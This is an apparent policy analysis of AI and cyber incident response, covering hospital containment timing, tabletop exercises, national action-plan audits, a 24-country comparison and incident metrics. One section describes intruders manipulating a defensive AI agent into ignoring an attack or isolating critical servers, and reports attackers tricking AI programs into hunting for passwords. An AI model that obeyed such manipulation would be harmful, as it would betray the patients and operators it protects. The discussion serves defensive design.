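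The number of breaches can rise even as defences improve, if attackers make more attempts. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 10% succeed, causing 100 breaches. If AI triples the attempts while better defences halve the success rate to 5%, there will be 150 breaches a month.

Defenders have advantages even when attacks are cheap. They know their own networks, can place detectors where they like, and can agree on a response in advance. The FBI's Jason Bilnoski told CyberScoop that the traditional defences remain the best answer because the basic steps of an attack have not changed. Darren Guccione, whose company Keeper Security sells such defences, warns in Zurier's article against layering AI onto a "broken foundation".

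The outcome at the hospital depends largely on how long staff wait at each stage. Suppose attackers need 180 minutes to gain privileged access.

| Stage | Old process | With AI and advance approval |
|---|---|---|
| The detector raises an alert | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| The alert waits in a queue | 60 minutes | 1 minute |
| An analyst investigates | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| A manager approves isolation | 75 minutes | None |
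| The machine goes offline | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| **Total** | **190 minutes** | **36 minutes** |

Under the old process, the hospital responds ten minutes too late. Advance approval alone, without AI, would cut the total to 115 minutes. Adding AI would let the hospital respond in time even if attackers needed only an hour. But if nobody is on duty and the tool isn't allowed to act on its own, nobody responds to the alert until morning, which gives the attackers more than enough time.

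AI therefore seems likely to widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced organisations more than it gives either attackers or defenders a general advantage. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, described a narrow "defenders' window" for strengthening security (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so their claim should be treated with some caution. A bank with its own operations centre can use such a window, but the November incidents suggest that it may already have closed for a small utility with no night staff.

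### Whether the defensive agent becomes a target

An AI agent that can read every log and disconnect any machine is an obvious target. An intruder can try to make it ignore the attack, or make it isolate a hospital's own servers, which would cause the disruption the intruder wants. The Daily Herald reports that attackers have already tricked AI programs on victims' computers into looking for passwords.

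Attackers targeted security software with wide permissions long before AI agents. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to network-monitoring software from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the intruders then compromised nine federal agencies. Such software can also do great damage without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals had to cancel procedures.

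An agent that has to ask before every action will be too slow, as supporters of wide permissions argue, but it needs far more freedom to read than to act. It has to see logs from the whole network to connect the nurse's login with the failed security tool, but it doesn't need the power to delete files, create accounts or change its own permissions.

The hospital could build this separation into the system. The AI model would read the logs and choose from a short list of actions, such as "isolate computer 417". A small conventional program would check the choice against the list of clinical machines and the hourly cap before carrying it out. An attacker who completely fooled the model could still cut off 20 office computers an hour, but could not shut down the scanners. The program would need its own credentials, which the model could not access.

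Those limits don't stop an attacker from manipulating the model into doing nothing, so the hospital should keep some simple alarms that work without AI, such as one that calls a technician whenever a security tool stops. Giving the model wide read access is also risky, because logs can contain patients' details and reveal how the network is laid out. The hospital can remove patients' names before giving the model the logs, and keep the logs on systems it controls.

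With those protections, a defensive agent is probably worth the added risk for an organisation that has staff to supervise it. The case is weaker for a small utility that would install the agent and leave it alone. Such a utility would do better to start with automatic rules that a technician can understand and reverse, and let a shared monitoring centre run the agent.

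## Testing a plan and checking that it was carried out

A hospital's containment plan can look sound and still fail because the only technician allowed to disconnect a server has changed phone number. National plans can fail for similar minor reasons, and they depend on dozens of agencies and companies whose staff may never have met. Governments can find some of these faults by rehearsing the plan, but they also have to check whether each agency did the work it was given.

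The cheapest way to rehearse a plan is a tabletop exercise, in which the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one without touching real systems. This tests whether they know who decides what, but not whether the equipment works. For example, an engineer at a water utility can say "I'd cut the model's link to the pumps" and the discussion moves on. In a live drill, the engineer has to cut the link and may find that the password has expired.

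### CISA's two exercises in 2024

On 13 June 2024, CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. They came from large companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services, and from small AI security firms such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI. The FBI, the NSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the departments of Defense and Justice also took part. The participants worked out how they would share information and respond together to a simulated cybersecurity incident in an AI-enabled system.

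Participants in a simulated AI attack said afterwards that such an attack would need a different playbook from a typical hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). This finding is useful but vague, and few others are public. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organisers wanted to see how companies handle an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, and where company and government plans fall short. CISA offers the first scenario on the same page, but no findings. It published a full after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), for its large national exercise. Outsiders can use such a report to check a year later whether anyone fixed the faults.

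Scale AI hosted the second exercise, which added infrastructure operators building AI into their operations. Participants tested a draft of CISA's playbook on sharing information about AI incidents. CISA says the two exercises helped refine the playbook, which it published on 14 January 2025, two weeks later than planned. Outsiders can't tell which parts changed without the draft.

In *Thoughts*, a commentary on the first exercise, Lucas praised how CISA ran it and wanted more like it, but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem. Lucas would start with the specific facts each party lacks, because those show what would persuade it to take part. An organiser could build an exercise around this idea by giving a developer's staff the record of an agent's commands, giving a hospital's staff the record of what changed on the hospital's servers, and timing how long the two teams take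 to combine the records.

### An hour with a faulty deepfake detector

An exercise doesn't need 50 specialists. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that fails when a great deal depends on it. In one scenario that Brennen describes, officials are using a tool that detects deepfakes (AI-generated videos that imitate real people) to assess a video with grave geopolitical consequences. A data scientist then discovers that the tool is biased. With invented details, the hour might go like this:

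- Minute 0: The facilitator shows a video of a general ordering an attack across a border. The tool has rated it fake, and the foreign ministry plans to say so publicly that evening.
- Minute 10: The player in the role of data scientist reports that the tool wrongly flags 40% of genuine videos in the general's language, against 5% in other languages.
- Minute 15: The foreign minister asks whether the video is fake. Three players give different answers, and nobody knows who may withdraw the tool's verdict.
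- Minute 30: A journalist calls to ask how the ministry checked the video. The press officer has not heard about the bias.
- Minute 45: The players stop using the tool for that language and send the video to human analysts, who will need six hours.
- Minute 50: The players list what went wrong and give each fault an owner and a deadline.

The bias matters more than the players may realise at minute 10. Suppose half of all videos like this one are fake, and the tool catches 90% of the fakes. If it also wrongly flags 5% of real videos, a flagged video is fake 95% of the time. If it wrongly flags 40% of them, that figure falls to 69%, so the minister was about to risk the country's credibility on a result with a 31% chance of being wrong.

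Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, setting out what to do with the system while staff look for the cause of a failure. With such a plan, the players could have made their minute-45 decision at minute 15. Brennen also lists nine topics that a response policy should address, including who makes decisions, how to reproduce a fault, when to watch a problem and when to step in, how to preserve evidence, and who will revise the policy. An organiser can score players against this list. These players would score badly on decisions and communication, and they never got as far as preserving the evidence.

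### Exercises since 2024

The US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise on 27 April 2026. Senior executives from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and about ten other companies attended, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The Army wanted their advice on where to invest in automated cyber defences, so the exercise seems to have been closer to a planning session than a test of how the Army would respond to an attack. Several of the companies sell such defences, so they had a financial interest in the advice they gave.

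While CISA's exercises tested whether specialists could work together, the research organisation RAND runs exercises that put players in the position of more senior officials, who would have to decide whether to shut down a service that millions of Americans use. Its "Day After AGI" series concerns artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Participants play the members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the group must recommend a response to an emergency that advanced AI has caused.

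Joint exercises between countries are less common. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had stable arrangements for cross-border warnings and joint exercises. They suggest learning from public health. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, in which several countries rehearsed how they would share information, mobilise staff and coordinate during an outbreak. An AI exercise could start with something modest, such as reaching the right official in another government outside working hours. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal suggests that many governments would struggle to do even this.

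CISA's playbook remains the clearest documented product of any of these exercises. Yet CISA, which runs exercises for other organisations, had no plan ready for a security incident of its own. In July 2026 it admitted that it had "missed" the chance to prepare one and had to write its own response playbook during the incident, according to kamal (2026), in *US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook*.

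### The Action Plan's eight actions, 16 months on

An exercise can't test an information-sharing centre that hasn't been set up, so the table gives the status of the Action Plan's eight incident response and security actions on 5 December 2026. "Done" means that an agency has published or launched what the plan recommended, and "partly done" means that it has done so for only part of the recommendation. "No public evidence" means that no product is public, even if officials have said they are working on one.

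| Action | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the AI-ISAC | No public evidence of a launch | A draft memo in February 2026, with no timetable |
| Give companies guidance on AI flaws and threats | Done so far, but the task continues | Guides on adopting AI agents (1 May 2026) and resisting attacks that use them (30 November 2026) |
| Pass known AI vulnerabilities on to companies | Partly done | Gold Eagle opened on 14 July 2026, but has published few results |
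| Refine the military's AI frameworks and toolkits | No public evidence | A June 2026 memorandum ordered standard testing methods by 3 October |
| Publish an intelligence standard on AI assurance | No public evidence | The same memorandum covers the intelligence agencies |
| Bring AI into response standards, practices and kits | Partly done | Draft profile (December 2025), workshop (May 2026) and ten practices (16 October 2026); nothing public on the kits |
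| Revise CISA's response playbooks | No public evidence | No revised edition of the 2021 playbooks |
| Encourage responsible sharing of AI vulnerabilities | Partly done | Executive Order 14409 (2 June 2026) and Gold Eagle |

That makes one action done, three partly done and four with no public evidence. A more generous auditor would count the AI-ISAC's draft memo as partial progress, but the memo doesn't give hospitals a way to receive warnings. Gold Eagle now does some of the AI-ISAC's intended work by telling infrastructure operators about software flaws that AI has found. Its published remit does not include circulating warnings about, for example, a new kind of prompt injection.

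The missing playbooks are the most surprising gap, since the main change was to make security chiefs consult a few named officials. Writing down that requirement takes little money and no new technology, but it does take staff and a leader with time for it, and CISA was short of both. In May 2026, Axios reported that Trump had yet to nominate a permanent director after the previous candidate, Sean Plankey, withdrew.

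NIST has made the most visible progress, but its profile is still a draft and it has not yet updated its main incident response guide. Progress on the response kits is harder to judge because an agency can buy laptops and storage without announcing it. The intelligence standard and the military's toolkits may also exist in classified form.

The plan proposed no new spending on any of this, as CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* noted in July 2025, and it did not explain how poorer utilities would pay for the defensive AI it urged them to adopt. On 3 September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026), a non-profit, announced a pilot with OpenAI to test how AI could improve the defences of state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. Results from the pilot will be needed to judge whether it makes small towns safer.

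A list of the plan's actions also leaves out much of what the government has done since. Whitford and Dress wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (July 2026) that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had veered from the plan. The plan did not include Gold Eagle, the White House Accord or the AI task force. The government could therefore improve the country's security by other means while missing most of the plan's targets, or complete every action without helping a hospital. A better audit would add questions about results, such as whether a rural hospital would hear within a day about a serious flaw in the AI agent it uses.

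Auditors also have to recheck finished work. CSC 2.0 (2025) does this for the 82 recommendations of the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to improve national cyber policy. It judged that the government had fully implemented about 48% of them by 2024 but only 35% by 2025. Nearly a quarter of the completed recommendations had lost that status. The Action Plan's one finished item, advice on AI agents from May 2026, could easily lose it too, because the advice may be out of date by spring 2027.

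### What CNAS recommended

Four months after the Action Plan, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, in which Egan, Michaels and Withers made nine recommendations for filling the plan's gaps. They praised the plan's ambition but called it a high-level blueprint that did not specify who had the authority to do what. They argued that preparing for AI disasters protects innovation, because a badly handled one could turn the public against the technology, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power.

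| Recommendation (November 2025) | Taken up by 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|
| 1. Make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks and fund it properly | Partly: more agencies work with it, but it is not the lead |
| 2. Protect AI whistleblowers, and plan for mandatory testing and information sharing | No public evidence of a federal law or plan |
| 3. Form a national security working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council | Partly: a task force with different leaders, since October 2026 |
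| 4. Prepare contingency plans for AI crises | No public evidence |
| 5. Have the working group report regularly to Congress | No public evidence |
| 6. Align policy with allies | Partly: joint guidance on AI agents with four allies, May 2026 |
| 7. Connect the responders, through company advice on CISA's playbooks, AI companies in the AI-ISAC and regular exercises | Partly: the Army's exercise, but no new playbooks or AI-ISAC |
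| 8. Set up a way to review incidents and learn from them | No public evidence |
| 9. Work with other countries, including adversaries, on responding to incidents in real time | No public evidence of work with adversaries |

None of CNAS's nine proposals has been fully adopted, and the partial matches between those proposals and current policy don't show that CNAS influenced it. A taskforce under CAISI that tests AI models for national security risks already existed when CNAS wrote. It had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But in October, Trump picked the intelligence director to coordinate AI policy.

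Recommendation 8 deserves more attention than it has had. An incident in the summer of 2026 was the kind that a body like the Cyber Safety Review Board could have studied, but DHS had already dismissed the board's members. Without a review, each agency learns only from the part of an incident that it saw.

Recommendation 9 is the most contentious, because an adversary that learns how the United States contains a runaway AI agent might learn how to make one harder to contain. But the two sides can share emergency contacts without sharing techniques. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, while they were aiming nuclear missiles at each other, because both wanted a way to explain an accident quickly.

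Several of the partial successes depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which could lapse this month. In March, CNAS (2026) noted that the administration's approach relies heavily on voluntary cooperation under the Act. If it does lapse, companies' lawyers will have a good reason to advise against sharing information.

### How 24 countries scored on incident response

Qiao and colleagues offer the broadest comparison between countries. Their November 2026 study covers the United States, Britain, Japan, China, three large EU members and 17 others, and draws on public information up to 31 August 2026. They answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, grouped these into 22 indicators and graded each indicator from S (the best) to D. They published their criteria but did not rank the countries or give them overall scores.

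For the indicator on incident response, the grades work as follows.

| Grade | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | An emergency plan that covers AI, a real AI incident that it has handled, a review or improvements afterwards, and either coordination between agencies or a record of recovery |
| A | A plan that covers AI; coordination, a review or a record of recovery; and either an exercise or a real incident |
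| B | A plan that covers AI, plus coordination, an exercise or a real incident |
| C | A plan that covers AI, an exercise or a real incident |
| D | None of these |

Exercises and real incidents count only if they took place in 2024 or later. About 40% of the countries earned an S or an A, which Qiao and colleagues treat as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds earned one of these grades for monitoring risks, but only a quarter did for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses, so governments have apparently found monitoring easier.

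The study comes from a programme of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, and many of its contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes. Readers might reasonably worry that it favours one of the countries assessed. The published criteria reduce that worry because anyone can use them to repeat the grading for a particular country.

The bigger problem is that the grades reward planning for AI incidents more than handling them. Suppose Country X has an emergency plan that mentions AI, a rule on which ministries coordinate, and one tabletop exercise from 2024. It earns an A without having dealt with an incident. Country Y has contained five AI incidents, restored the systems and published a review each time, all under a general cyber plan that never mentions AI. Despite this record, it earns a C, because every higher grade requires a plan that covers AI specifically.

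Documents are still worth collecting because they are public and easy to compare. Lacking a plan is stronger evidence of weakness than having one is of strength. Suppose half of all countries could handle a serious AI incident well, and 90% of those countries have a plan for one, compared with 60% of the rest. Finding a plan then raises the chance that a country is capable from 50% to only 60%, while finding that it has none lowers the chance to 20%. However, Qiao and colleagues warn that failing to find a document does not prove that none exists, and a secretive government may look less prepared than it is.

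An unannounced drill would reveal much more. If 80% of capable countries and 10% of the others would pass one, a pass would raise the chance that a country is capable from 50% to 89%. In Australia, one of the 24, no document would have revealed that Services Australia checked its public inbox once a day, or that a warning would take four days to reach the national cyber agency. A tester could have found this out by sending a staged report on a Friday evening and waiting to see when it reached the agency.

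### Measures that show whether a plan works

An organisation can collect evidence of this kind about itself with a few simple measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the start of an incident to its discovery | It leaves out incidents that nobody has found |
| Time to contain | From discovery until the agent or intruder can do no more harm | Staff may declare success too early |
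| Time to notify | From discovery until someone who can act has read the warning | An email to an unwatched inbox looks like a notice |
| Time to patch | From confirming a flaw to installing the fix | An average hides the few machines that nobody updated |
| Share of staff drilled | Staff who took part in an exercise this year, divided by all staff with a role in the plan | Attendance doesn't prove skill |
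| Share of near-misses reported | In a random sample of logs, near-misses that staff had reported, divided by all near-misses found | A small sample may contain only two or three |

The table omits the number of incidents because that figure is the easiest to misread. Suppose a developer's AI agents cause 100 control incidents in a year and its monitors catch 20% of them, so it reports 20. The next year it improves both its containment and its monitoring. The agents cause 60 incidents and the monitors catch 70%, so it reports 42. The actual number has fallen by 40%, but the reported number has more than doubled, so a newspaper could report a sharp rise in incidents.

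The same caution applies to national figures. Qiao and colleagues show that the number of recorded incidents is rising in a database that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compiles from media reports. They warn that growth in these records is not the same as growth in actual incidents, because coverage and collection methods also change.

The developer can correct its incident count if it knows what share of incidents its monitors miss. To estimate that share, its staff could stage 50 harmless breaches without warning the monitoring team. If the monitors catch 35, the detection rate is about 70%, and dividing the 42 reported incidents by 0.7 gives an estimate of 60. With only 50 staged breaches, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, which puts the real number of incidents between about 52 and 75. Even 75 is well below the previous year's 100. The method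 works only if the staged breaches are as hard to spot as real ones, but staff tend to stage the kinds they have already thought of.

Measuring time to detect can similarly make good work look bad. A company that detects ten incidents after two days each has an average of two days. If it then searches its old logs and finds an eleventh that went unnoticed for 58 days, as the Medicare breach did, the average rises to about seven days, even though the company is now better informed. A manager whose bonus depends on the average therefore has a financial reason not to search. The company can remove that incentive by reporting incidents from old logs separately and rewarding the people who find them.
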